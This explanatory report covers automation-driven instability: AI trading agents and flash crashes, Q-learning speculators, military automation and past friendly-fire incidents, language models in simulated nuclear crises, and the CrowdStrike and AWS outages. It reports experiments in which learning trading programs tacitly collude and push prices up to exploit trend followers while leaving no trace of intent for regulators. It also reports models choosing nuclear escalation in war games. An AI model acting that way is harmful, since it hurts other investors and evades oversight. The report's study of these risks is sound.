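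These ratings don't show that real trading firms lack such controls. A paper may leave out a safeguard that a live system has, and none of the seven releases can send an order to a broker until someone adds that ability. A language model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, did most of the detailed code audit, though three separate runs agreed on 56 of 63 ratings and the researchers checked the most important parts with other methods. The audit is more useful as a warning to anyone who plans to connect one of these research programs to a brokerage account.

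### How much depends on the simulation

In the experiment, 400 agents always crashed a market about as deep as that for a thinly traded share. In a market five times deeper, it took 1,500 agents to cause a crash every time. Wang and Saxena point out that 1,500 is only about 1 per cent of the agent-run accounts that the brokerage Robinhood reported in September 2026. But those agents would need to hold an average of $30,000 each in the same share and all act on the same false report within minutes.

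Timing matters even more. The agents in the main experiment all decided every 240 seconds. When each had its own interval of one to ten minutes, 400 agents crashed the market in only 13 per cent of runs, although 600 still did so in 97 per cent. Giving the agents five different investment styles also cut the share of runs in which 200 agents caused a crash, from about 92 per cent to 4, but 400 still caused one every time.

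Each of these changes raises the number of agents needed for a crash without removing the danger. But the researchers mostly changed one thing at a time. Real agents would differ in timing, style, position and order size all at once, so the number needed in practice could be considerably higher than in any single test.

In most runs, the agents followed a table of probabilities based on the models' earlier answers instead of live decisions. To check whether this affected the results, the researchers had Luna make a separate decision for each agent during the ten minutes after the headline, using prices that the agents' own sales had already moved. The market crashed in 9 of 10 runs with 200 agents and all 5 runs with 400, the same as with the table.

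Other assumptions probably make the simulated market safer than a real one. Its ordinary traders always know that the share is worth $100, never run out of money and never leave. In real crashes, buyers may not know whether the news is true, and they may be short of capital or cancel their bids. The simulation also leaves out high-frequency firms and ordinary investors' stop orders, which could add to the selling. On the other hand, nobody in the simulation denies the report, whereas the Associated Press took only minutes to expose the hoax published in its name.

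The ordinary traders know the share's value perfectly, which may also make the halt look better than it would be in practice. Wang and Saxena tested a case in which the news was true and the share lost 8 per cent of its value. Without controls, the agents pushed the price 9.6 to 11.1 per cent below the share's new value. With the halt and loss limit, the price settled within 0.1 per cent of that value because the ordinary traders already knew it. If they had to learn it partly from the agents' selling, a halt could delay the correct price as well as prevent a false one.

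## Experiments on whether AI traders destabilise markets without an attacker

AI traders could destabilise a market even when nobody is trying to deceive them, by copying one another's trades or by continuing to buy a share because its price is rising. Researchers have tested language models for both behaviours, mostly in laboratory games originally designed for people. The models have usually shown less of either behaviour than people do, but other experiments with AI traders have produced bubbles and crowded trades.

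### Herding

Hansen and Lee, economists at the US Federal Reserve, used language models to repeat a herding experiment that Cipriani and Guarino ran in 2009 with 32 finance professionals (*Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, 2025). They gave the models nearly the same instructions as the professionals. Each trader privately gets a coloured signal, which is an imperfect clue to whether an asset's value is high or low. The trader also sees what others have done and may herd by copying them.

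Copying earlier traders is profitable only when the price has responded too little to their trades, perhaps because nobody can tell whether they knew anything. Suppose an asset is equally likely to be worth $0 or $100, and each trader has a signal that is right 70 per cent of the time. Two traders buy, so both probably had good signals. The third has a bad signal, which cancels out one of the good ones and leaves a 70 per cent chance that the asset is worth $100, or an average value of $70. If the price is still $50, the third trader should ignore the bad signal and buy. But if the price has risen to about $84 to reflect both purchases, the third trader should sell.

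The results favoured the models.

| | Language models | Finance professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions based on the private signal | 61–97% | 46–51% |
| Decisions that ignored it because of earlier trades | 0–9% | about 20% |

The ranges cover different versions of the experiment. The models' figures are averages across four models that are now old, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When the models did ignore their signals, they traded against the crowd.

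The models relied too much on their signals, however, and sometimes missed a profit because they didn't account for what earlier trades revealed. Hansen and Lee therefore added guidance on how to maximise profit, which the professionals had not received. With it, the models followed the crowd when that was profitable, though still not readily. Hansen and Lee point out that a trading firm would probably give its agents similar guidance, so the most reassuring result comes from the models least like a firm's agents, those without the guidance.

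Changing the colours also had a large effect. The original experiment used neutral colours, but when Hansen and Lee made red stand for good news and green for bad, the models made very few rational choices. This problem could arise in practice, since share-price screens in mainland China show gains in red and losses in green.

The experiment also gave each trader a separate signal, so it didn't test what happens when all the traders read the same thing. They can then make the same mistake without herding, which Hansen and Lee treat as a separate question. Such shared mistakes caused the damage when Ross and colleagues gave all their models the same hostile commentary.

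Models may also resist the influence of other traders but still follow other sources. Ren and colleagues contrast the Federal Reserve result with *Fin-Bias*, a study in which models largely copied whatever analyst rating appeared in a report, even a fake one. Nobody has tested which tendency is stronger in a live market.

### Bubbles

In a bubble, traders pay far more for an asset than it is worth. Economists have produced bubbles in the laboratory since the 1980s, even when the traders had all the information they needed to work out the asset's value.

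Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Trading*, ran one of these experiments on six language models. In each market, 20 copies of a single model traded for 30 rounds. Every trader started with four shares and 100 units of cash. Each round, a share paid a dividend of 0.4 or 1 with equal probability, and cash earned 5 per cent interest. After the last round, the experimenters bought back every share for 14 units.

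The share is worth 14 throughout, because 14 units of cash earn 0.7 in interest, the same as the average dividend. A trader who pays 28 gives up 1.4 in interest for an average dividend of 0.7, and also loses 14 at the end if they still hold the share.

The researchers reported the average squared difference between the price and 14. The table gives the square root of that average, which is a typical gap in the same units as the price.

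| Traders | Typical gap | What the price did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.7 | Stayed near 14 |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 | Stayed near 14 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.8 | Fell well below 14, then recovered |
| Mistral Large | 2.4 | Small bubble, then a fall below 14 |
| Grok-2 | 4.2 | Bubble and crash |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.1 | Rose steadily without crashing |
| All six models together | 2.4 | Near 14 in two markets, a bubble in the third |
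| People, average of 19 markets | 20.7 | Large bubble |

Even the worst model stayed far closer to the true value than people did. But three of the six models produced some kind of bubble, and mixing the models didn't reliably prevent one. The ranking of the models is uncertain because each was tested in only a few markets.

The test may measure the models' ability to do arithmetic more than how they tend to behave as traders. The instructions let them calculate the share's value with one division, and they may well have read about this famous experiment during training. Real shares don't come with a known dividend and a guaranteed final price. The models' trading strategies also varied less than people's did, which helps only while the models value the share correctly.

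*Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) is less reassuring. It finds that AI traders pick up human investors' habits from their training text, including a tendency to expect recent price trends to continue. They also act on their beliefs more consistently than people do, buying when they expect a price to rise. A person with the same expectation may be too busy or nervous to buy, and surveys often find only a weak link between investors' stated expectations and their holdings. Changing the prompt changed the size of the bubbles the AI traders produced, so a model's tendency to produce bubbles isn't fixed.

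Larger simulations can also produce bubbles. In Ren and colleagues' TwinMarket, which had up to 1,000 AI investors, optimistic beliefs spread, and the optimists' buying raised the price, which seemed to prove them right.

### Similar prompts and shared holdings

In *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, Alejandro Lopez-Lira (2025) simulated a stock market in which language models traded. Similar prompts produced similar trades, which could make the market less stable, according to Ren and colleagues. A prompt can therefore act as a shared rule. If thousands of investors tell their agents to "protect me from big losses", many of the agents may sell after the same fall, even though the investors have never met and none of them specified a selling price.

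Using different models might help, because Ren and colleagues also cite a test in which each model kept to its own trading style. But another study they review found that most models prefer technology shares and large companies, so agents that trade differently from day to day could still end up owning the same shares.

Shared holdings can spread a crash from one asset to another. In *Understanding flash crash contagion and systemic risk*, Paulin, Calinescu and Wooldridge (2018) modelled funds that had borrowed to buy overlapping sets of assets, while algorithmic traders set the prices. The simulated funds followed fixed rules and didn't use language models.

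Suppose a fund has $10 million of its own money and $100 million of assets, half in share X and half in share Y. Its lender requires a 10 per cent margin. A flash crash cuts the price of X by 5 per cent, so the fund loses $2.5 million. Its remaining $7.5 million supports only $75 million of assets, so it must sell $22.5 million of the $97.5 million it still holds. If it sells Y to avoid selling X at a bad price, Y falls too. A second fund that owns Y and Z may then have to sell Z, so the crash can spread from X to Z even though no fund owns both.

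In Paulin and colleagues' simulations, the danger depended strongly on how the algorithmic traders behaved, how the funds managed their borrowing and which funds held which assets. More overlap between the funds' holdings made the system more stable in some conditions, so counting shared holdings isn't enough to predict a crash. Paulin and colleagues also concluded that precautions might work better than reactions during a crash, because the losses spread so quickly.

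### Speculators that learn to exploit trend followers

Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji obtained the most worrying results with a different kind of AI. Their traders use Q-learning, in which a program keeps a table of the estimated profit from each action in each situation and updates it after every trade. If the estimate for buying after good news is $10 and the next such trade earns $20, a program that gives new experience a tenth of the weight raises the estimate to $11. The researchers don't give the program a strategy. It tries actions at random at first, then increasingly chooses those with the highest estimates.

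Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, summarises two experiments. In the first, several programs received the same information about an asset's value. If they all traded heavily on it, they would move the price against one another and earn little. The programs learned to trade less heavily and share higher profits, as a cartel would, although they couldn't communicate.

The programs avoided trading heavily for two different reasons, depending on how much random trading there was. With little random trading, they learned that heavy trading could move the price past a threshold, after which the others would trade aggressively and reduce everyone's profits. With a lot of random trading, they learned to avoid heavy trading after a few unlucky losses, which Goldstein calls "artificial stupidity". In both cases, prices contained less information and the market became less liquid.

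In the second experiment, the programs could plan ahead by predicting how a trade would change the market later. The experiment also included trend followers, who buy because the price has risen. After good news, the programs together pushed the price above its true value, drew in the trend followers and then sold to them.

In an example with invented numbers, good news raises a share's true value from $100 to $102. The programs buy 10,000 shares at an average of $102 and push the price to $104. Trend followers then push it to $106, and the programs sell them the 10,000 shares at an average of $105 as the price falls. The programs make $30,000, and the trend followers have lost the same amount on those shares once the price returns to $102.

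This is difficult to coordinate. Each program has an incentive to sell at $106 before the others do. And if one doesn't join in at the beginning, the others can do little to punish it, because there is no bubble yet. The programs overcame both problems without communicating, by learning rules that depended on how the price had moved. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) reports that they settled on this strategy when trend following was strong. In terms of loop gain, trend followers supply the feedback and the programs learn to profit from it.

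Human speculators can exploit trend followers too. *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (2026) credits De Long, Shleifer, Summers and Waldmann with showing that rational speculators may amplify trends, and proves a similar result for learning agents. Its new finding seems to be that several programs can do this together without an agreement. Regulators who suspect traders of working together usually look for messages or other signs of intent, which these programs would not leave.

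Goldstein argues that such results carry over well to real markets because the programs, unlike people, can't tell whether they are in a laboratory. That is true of a program that relies on a table of expected profits, but a strategy it learns in a simulation can still fail elsewhere. Real trend followers may give up after losing money a few times, and rivals change their methods while a program is still learning. The experiment also produces a bubble that deflates, which isn't necessarily a flash crash, although it leaves trend followers holding overpriced shares that they may all want to sell at once.

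### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from differences in the experiments.

| Experiment | What the traders aim for | Can they profit by moving the price? | What they share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hansen and Lee | Profit, with guidance only in some versions | No | The record of past trades | Little herding |
| Henning and colleagues | Profit | In principle | Rules that reveal the true value | Small bubbles or none |
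| Lopez-Lira | Whatever the prompt describes | In principle | Similar prompts | Similar trades |
| Paulin and colleagues | Staying within borrowing limits | No | Holdings | Falls that spread |
| Dou, Goldstein and Ji | Long-term profit | Yes, and they learn how | Information about value | Bubbles at trend followers' expense |

An instruction to maximise profit doesn't lead to the same behaviour in every market. Henning and colleagues' models also pursued profit, but in most of their markets the price stayed fairly close to the true value. The models had no trend followers to exploit, so the experiments couldn't show whether they would have done so.

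A trader's incentive to start a bubble also depends on whether it can later profit from the price change it causes. In the herding experiment, a purchase changes the price for the next trader, not the buyer, so the buyer has no reason to start one. Dou, Goldstein and Ji's programs trade repeatedly in the same market and can sell at the price they have pushed up.

Whether the traders shared inputs explains much of the remaining difference between the experiments' results. Hansen and Lee's traders had separate signals, while Lopez-Lira's traders had similar prompts and Paulin and colleagues' funds had overlapping holdings.

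The kind of AI also matters. Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025) discusses an experiment in which Q-learning programs and language models faced the same choice of whether to withdraw their money from an investment fund. Suppose a fund holds $1,000 for ten investors and can sell assets quickly only at a 10 per cent discount. If five investors withdraw $100 each, the fund must sell assets worth $556 to pay them, leaving the other five with about $89 each, so anyone who expects others to withdraw has a reason to do so first.

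The language models followed economic theory more closely than the Q-learning programs and didn't overreact, but their behaviour as a group was harder to predict. The Q-learning programs tended to act together, often all leaving too early because they had been rewarded for doing so before.

Ren and colleagues describe several language models that developers have trained further with trading profits or portfolio returns as the reward. Such a model learns from its results, as a Q-learning program does, but can also read news and plan. The herding and bubble experiments used general-purpose models, so their reassuring results may not hold for models trained this way.

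### Project Logos

Central banks have started an experiment that could address some of these gaps. In June 2026 the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, announced a simulated market in which language models act as portfolio managers. It is working with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank on the project (BIS, *Project Logos*, 2026).

The researchers will compare the models with managers that follow fixed rules, under the same conditions. Rule-based managers can also crowd into the same trades, so a fall that happens with both kinds isn't evidence against language models. The researchers also want to find out what makes the models' decisions alike, whether stress amplifies this similarity and which interventions change it.

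The project is meant to produce a proof of concept and a report, according to a BIS poster. BIS describes the work as ongoing and has given no results. Even good results would be of little use for understanding the fastest crashes, because the project studies how managers divide money among assets, a much slower decision than whether to cancel a bid.

The Bank of England has also been running simulations. In April 2026 it rejected a parliamentary committee's criticism that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI, according to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026).

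### How much trading AI agents do

Software makes most trades, but language models decide very few of them at large financial firms. The best figures are from *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a Bank of England survey conducted with the Financial Conduct Authority. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports the results for the 105 firms that completed the full questionnaire.

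| Use of AI agents | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Have deployed agents of any kind | 80% |
| Agents that support people's decisions | 80% |
| Agents that act within set rules | 46% |
| Agents that need approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Agents with broad autonomy | 2% |
| Use agents to execute trades, or plan to within a year | at most 9% |

Two per cent of 105 firms is about two firms, and 9 per cent is about nine. These are counts of firms, so they don't show how much money the agents control, and one large firm could matter more than all the others. The firms described their own systems, and they include insurers and banks that do little trading.

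Large trading firms seem similarly cautious. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater don't let AI decide trades on its own, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026).

Keeping a person in charge slows the decision down but doesn't necessarily make it independent. If analysts at 50 firms ask the same model about the same news and usually accept its answer, their trades will share its mistakes. Outside suppliers provide 53 per cent of the AI systems the surveyed firms consider most important. 凤凰网 reports that only 24 per cent of firms said they understood suppliers' systems in depth, and 81 per cent relied mainly on the suppliers' own assurances.

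Regulators expect agents to do more. In the speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said that AI was "reshaping finance at speed". The Bank's Financial Policy Committee warned in November that increasingly autonomous systems could amplify volatility and liquidity shortages, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). The survey included few autonomous agents, so this warning is mainly about what could happen as their use grows.

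Ordinary investors may be adopting AI trading agents faster. Wang and Saxena's comparison with Robinhood implies that the brokerage had reported roughly 150,000 agent-run accounts by September 2026. That figure doesn't show how often the agents trade, how much money they manage or whether their owners approve each order.

Six leading models also traded with real money in Alpha Arena, a public contest that Ren and colleagues review. They made leveraged bets on cryptocurrency prices, and most lost money over a short season. Some projects sell their own tokens alongside an investment agent, but a token's price is a poor guide to how much the agent trades or earns. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (2026) found that hype about AI had inflated the prices of these tokens, which then fell by 93 per cent on average.

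None of this shows whether agents at different firms are already moving prices together. Ren and colleagues found no study that records coordination across firms in a live market. Economists have long had a test for one-sided trading, which checks whether more investors buy or sell the same share than chance would explain, but no study in the survey applied it to live AI agents. To apply it, researchers would need to know which accounts the agents control, but Goldstein notes that no available data show which traders use which algorithms.

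## Evidence from military systems and computer networks

When fast software fails in a weapon or a computer network, the damage is often harder to undo than a bad trade.

### Flash war

Paul Scharre argues that opposing automated forces could escalate a conflict much as trading programs drove down prices in 2010, a scenario he calls a "flash war". He told the podcast 80,000 Hours that some air and missile defences have been able to fire automatically since at least the 1980s, because certain threats arrive too fast for people to respond. He expects such automation to spread along whole front lines over several decades, with swarms of thousands of drones on each side. Commanders could still change the drones' general instructions, but they couldn't intervene in real time.

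A stock exchange can halt trading when prices move too fast, but nobody can impose a similar pause on two armies at war. Scharre also worries about orders that require judgement. A soldier told to defend himself but not start a war can understand the order even if nobody has spelled out what it means in practice. Scharre doubts that AI systems would understand the consequences of their actions in the same way.

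Defense One's *When 'Killer Robots' Declare War* gives a harmless example of feedback between automated systems. Two booksellers on Amazon used software to set their prices. One program set its price at 1.27059 times the other's, and the other set its price at 0.9983 times the first's. Each round therefore raised both prices by about 27 per cent, and in April 2011 the price of a textbook on fly genetics passed $23.6 million. At that rate, a book priced at $100 would reach $23.6 million in about 52 rounds.

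Automated forces could form a similar loop. Suppose country A's software answers every 10 attacks with 12, and country B's answers every 10 with 9. Although B's software launches fewer attacks than it receives, each full round multiplies the number of attacks by 1.2 × 0.9, or 1.08. At one round a second, 10 attacks become about 1,000 within a minute. Neither country can find this multiplier by testing its own software, because it also depends on software that the enemy keeps secret.

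According to the Defense One essay, this danger would probably be worst between computer networks that automatically "hack back" by tracing an intrusion and attacking its source. If people notice the exchange and want to end it, they face a prisoner's dilemma. Both countries would be better off if both stopped, but whichever stops first leaves itself open to attack. Hacking back wasn't US policy when the essay appeared in 2015.

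No flash war has happened, so the evidence for one comes from analogy and from games. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) describes a war game that the research organisation RAND held about a future crisis in East Asia. Human players commanded automated forces and could decide how much freedom to give them. Some players tried to show resolve by giving their forces more freedom. Systems set to act automatically then used force in a situation the players hadn't foreseen, and their speed led to escalation that nobody had intended.

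The game shows how the danger could arise even when people choose the settings. But it was one game with one scenario, so it can't show how likely such escalation is. Wong and colleagues recommend playing out more scenarios, and suggest studying past cases in which automated weapons hit friendly forces or civilians.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, US Patriot batteries, which fire guided missiles at incoming missiles and aircraft, shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people. The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March 2003. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) explains how several faults combined.

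As the Tornado began its descent, the battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The classification criteria were very broad because they covered such missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have had. The battery then sent an electronic identification friend or foe (IFF) query, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, but received no answer. The Tornado's encrypted IFF had a fault, probably a failed power supply, and its crew didn't know. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded that code into the battery. The equipment that would have given the battery a wider picture of the airspace was still on its way from the United States.

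The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. Their training taught them to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

The human decision added little protection because the crew relied on mostly the same evidence as the computer. The missing IFF reply was already one of the computer's reasons for classifying the Tornado as a missile, so it shouldn't have counted as a second reason to fire.

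On 2 April a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, explains that after the Tornado's loss, crews kept their batteries on standby to prevent automatic firing. Then a false track resembling a ballistic missile appeared, probably because of electromagnetic interference. The operator switched the battery from standby to ready to prepare for the threat. But the battery was also in automatic firing mode, so the switch had the same effect as an order to fire, and the battery fired at once. The interceptor hit the F/A-18 for reasons that investigators couldn't establish.

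The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defense secretary, pointed out how rarely the batteries had a real target to engage. Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles during a campaign in which coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights. The two fatal errors amounted to only about 1 in 20,000 flights, but they made up 18 per cent of the 11 Patriot engagements. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and the number of errors had stayed the same, friendly aircraft would have accounted for 0.2 per cent of engagements. A largely automatic system made sense for the heavy missile attacks its designers had in mind, but it suited this war poorly.

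Scharre presents both shootdowns as normal accidents in Perrow's sense, while *Machine Failing* (2024) attributes them to flaws in how armed forces buy and develop software. The evidence on the Tornado favours the second view. The Defense Science Board found that IFF had already performed very poorly in many exercises, and Perrow's theory excludes large, avoidable mistakes. The loss of the F/A-18 fits Perrow's theory better, because a precaution, a false track and a confusing combination of settings interacted in a way the operator didn't expect.

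In both cases, the error led to one mistaken engagement and no opposing system responded, so neither was a flash war. The cases are evidence of what can happen when people trust a fast system that is wrong, but they don't show that automated forces would provoke one another.

Friendly fire has continued since then, and automation isn't necessarily to blame. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US F/A-18 over the Red Sea. The U.S. Navy blamed too little joint training and poor teamwork, and Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) also cites failed equipment. *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) reports that Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15Es in March 2026. New Lines Magazine's commentary *A 'Friendly Fire' Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) connected that loss with AI, but reports at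 the time disagreed over whether a Patriot or a Kuwaiti fighter had fired, so it would be premature to count it as an automation failure.

### Stanislav Petrov's decision

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. The officer on duty near Moscow, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, was supposed to report an attack, but he told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflecting off clouds for missile launches.

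Petrov used information that the system lacked. He knew that the system was new and that new equipment often failed, and he thought a real American first strike would involve far more than five missiles. He also called the ground radar operators, who saw nothing, but their radars could detect missiles only after they had come over the horizon, so this did not rule out an attack. Petrov later said he had thought the chance of a real attack was about 50 per cent.

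Nobody knows whether Petrov saved the world, as people often say, because his superiors might also have doubted a report of an attack by five missiles. His decision still shows the value of a person who is free to question the warning itself. The Patriot crew could in principle have questioned theirs, but they believed that a missile was coming straight at them, and their training emphasised speed.

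Keeping a person involved does not always prevent mistakes. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that they had mistaken for an attacking aircraft.

### Language models in simulated crises

Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Scharre, suggested that a language model might handle a false warning better than a rigid program, because it could be trained to be cautious and would have some idea of the stakes and of what a real attack would look like. Simulations give reasons to doubt that these advantages would be enough.

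In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each turn, both sides chose simultaneously from 30 actions ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that model knew it was an accident. The table shows the share of games in which each model reached a given level.

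| Model | Tactical nuclear use or higher | Threat of a strategic nuclear strike or higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

GPT-5.2 started two all-out wars, both by accident. It had chosen a final nuclear warning in one and a more limited nuclear campaign in the other, but the simulation escalated both choices to all-out war. In a real crisis, the other side would have had no way to tell that the escalation was accidental.

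Time pressure seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 reached tactical nuclear use in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The games with deadlines used different scenarios, which may explain some of the difference. A limit of 12 or 20 turns also differs from having only a second to make a decision.

The models were poor at ending a crisis. None chose any of the eight available concessions, even when losing. After one side took a nuclear action, including threats and alerts, the other de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time. An earlier simulation, in which eight simulated countries chose from 27 actions over a 14-day crisis, gave similar results. Every model escalated at first, according to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025).

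A much larger test produced far less nuclear use. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 scenarios, varying the countries and wording, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time. They recommended nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent of answers.

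The two studies' results differ partly because Jensen and colleagues counted single answers, while Payne counted whole games, which lasted about 16 turns on average. A model that chose nuclear use on 2 per cent of turns would do so at least once in about 28 per cent of such games, still well below Payne's 64 to 86 per cent. Payne's models were also competing against an opponent who kept escalating, which probably explains much of the remaining gap.

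The answers in the larger test were also unstable. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times and shuffled the options. In the crisis scenarios, a model gave the same answer all five times in only 43 per cent of cases. In 24 per cent, its answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options, so an adviser could get a different kind of recommendation by asking again.

The language a model reasons in can change its decision. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models whether to launch a nuclear strike on a country that couldn't retaliate. In a scenario where the attacker was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93 per cent of runs when told to reason in English and in 37 per cent when told to reason in Japanese. The rest of the prompt was the same English text. Five other models launched in most runs whatever the language.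 The prompt presented the decision as a move in a game that the models were told to win, so these rates are weak evidence of what a model would advise a real government.

None of these experiments compares the models with people given the same questions. They also test models that give advice, not weapons that fire without approval. Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will remain in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The more immediate risk is that a model's advice shapes the options those people see.

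### When a faster decision helps

An important reply to the flash war argument is that weapons take time to arrive. A missile has to travel to its target, while a price can fall and recover in, say, a second.

| Threat | Distance when detected | Time until it arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Intercontinental missile | 10,000 km | About 30 minutes |
| Subsonic cruise missile | 300 km | 20 minutes |
| Supersonic missile skimming the sea | 30 km | 38 seconds |
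| Short-range rocket | 5 km | 17 seconds |
| Malicious network traffic from another continent | 6,000 km | 0.03 seconds |

If a cruise missile is 20 minutes away, deciding in one second instead of one minute saves about 5 per cent of the available time. The commander would usually do better to spend that minute checking whether the missile is real. Against the supersonic missile or the rocket, a one-minute decision comes too late.

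The reply therefore works for many long-range attacks but fails for short-range defence and cyber operations. It is also weaker for nuclear weapons than it first appears. Leaders may have only minutes to decide, because detecting and confirming a launch uses up much of the 30 minutes, and a government that fears losing its missiles in their silos may want to fire them before the attack lands.

Automation can help leaders without making the decision for them. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, warn that faster conventional warfare could leave leaders less time to step back from nuclear use, but also say that automated systems could give them more time. For example, software that confirms a launch two minutes sooner gives a president two more minutes to think. Using software to choose the response faster helps the president only if someone uses the time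 saved to check that choice.

Even short-range defence may allow more time than crews assume. The Patriot crew in Kuwait had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and using a little more of that time might have saved the Tornado.

### The CrowdStrike update

Computer networks provide better evidence of automation causing large-scale damage. CrowdStrike sells security software that looks for signs of attack on its customers' computers. The company regularly sends those computers small files describing new methods of attack, so that the software can recognise them within minutes.

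On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent out a faulty file that required 21 pieces of information, but the program on customers' computers supplied only 20. When the program looked for the twenty-first, it read memory it shouldn't have. The program ran in the core of Windows, where such an error crashes the whole machine. Many computers then crashed again every time they restarted. CrowdStrike's automatic checks had missed the mismatch because they contained a bug.

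CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then it had crashed about 8.5 million computers, according to Microsoft's estimate, or roughly 109,000 a minute. Repairs took far longer because a computer that can't start usually can't download a correction. Staff had to fix many machines by hand, and some airlines cancelled flights for days.

This was a correlated error with almost no feedback. The computers crashed because they had all received the same file at almost the same time, not because one crash caused the next. Some customers had stayed on an older version of the CrowdStrike program to avoid new bugs. That didn't protect them, because the delay applied only to the program and not to the files describing new attacks.

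If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1 per cent of the computers first and waited for problems, it might have crashed about 85,000 of them instead of 8.5 million. CrowdStrike adopted this kind of staged release afterwards.

### The Amazon Web Services failure

The failure at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, involved much more interaction between programs. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces it to the software that maintains the internet addresses of DynamoDB, a database on which many other services depend. One program regularly writes a plan listing the addresses that customers' computers should use. Three copies of a second program put the plans into effect, so that the system can survive the failure of one copy. On the night of 19 October 2025, two of the copies interfered with each other:

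1. The first copy checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, then ran into unusual delays.
2. The second copy put a much newer plan into effect and began deleting old plans.
3. The first copy finally applied its plan, which was now badly out of date, over the newer one.
4. The second copy deleted that plan because it was old, which removed every address for the database in AWS's Northern Virginia region.

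The automatic system couldn't repair the empty record, so engineers had to do it themselves. The first copy's check was correct when it ran but wrong by the time that copy acted on it, like the fatal turn in Pan and colleagues' game of Snake. Having three copies protected AWS against the failure of one but also made this collision possible.

Engineers restored the addresses in a little over two and a half hours, but the disruption lasted about 14 and a half hours. Two feedback loops help explain the difference.

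One loop affected the software that manages AWS's physical servers. Each server needs a regularly renewed registration, called a lease, before it can take on new work. Many leases expired during the outage, and afterwards a huge number of servers needed new ones at once. Suppose 100,000 servers request leases, the software can process 100 requests a second, and each request expires after a minute. The software processes 6,000 in time. The other 94,000 expire, and new requests replace them at the back of the queue. If the software still processes the expired requests, that takes more than 15 minutes, and by then the new requests have expired too. AWS's software got stuck in a similar way until engineers limited the incoming work and restarted some of the machines it ran on.

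The other loop involved a safeguard. AWS's load balancers spread customers' traffic across many machines and use automatic health checks to remove any machine that seems to have failed. Some new machines had not yet received their network settings, so they failed the checks even though nothing was wrong with them. They passed the next check and returned to service, then failed again. The constant changes overloaded the checking system, which began to remove healthy capacity in bulk. Engineers stopped this by switching off automatic removal.

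That second loop resembles market makers cancelling their bids. Removing one failed machine is sensible, but when many machines seem to fail together, removing them all leaves too little capacity for the traffic. AWS responded by limiting how much capacity one load balancer can remove when health checks fail.

### Provoking a defence into blocking its own users

An attacker can deliberately cause a failure like the one at AWS, where health checks accidentally removed healthy machines. Many websites lock an account after several wrong passwords. This stops people from guessing passwords, but it also lets anyone who knows a username lock out its owner. If a company has 10,000 employees and locks accounts for half an hour after five wrong attempts, an attacker can keep them all out with about 28 attempts a second, without ever logging in.

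The same weakness exists wherever a defence acts on a sign of danger that an outsider can produce. A firewall may block an internet address that sends suspicious traffic, but for some kinds of traffic an attacker can forge the sender's address and get an innocent customer or supplier blocked. In other cases thousands of people share one address, and one person's misbehaviour gets them all blocked. These attacks need little skill because the attacker only has to trigger the firewall, which then does the blocking.

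Making the defence faster or more sensitive can make the attack easier. A website can reduce the danger by slowing repeated login attempts instead of locking the account, or by asking for a second proof of identity. It can also limit how many accounts the software may lock before a person reviews the pattern. Each of these measures gives a real intruder a slightly better chance of getting in, so the choice depends on whether a break-in or a lockout would do more harm. In a hospital, for instance, locking out doctors may do more harm than a break-in.

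### The danger of slow repairs

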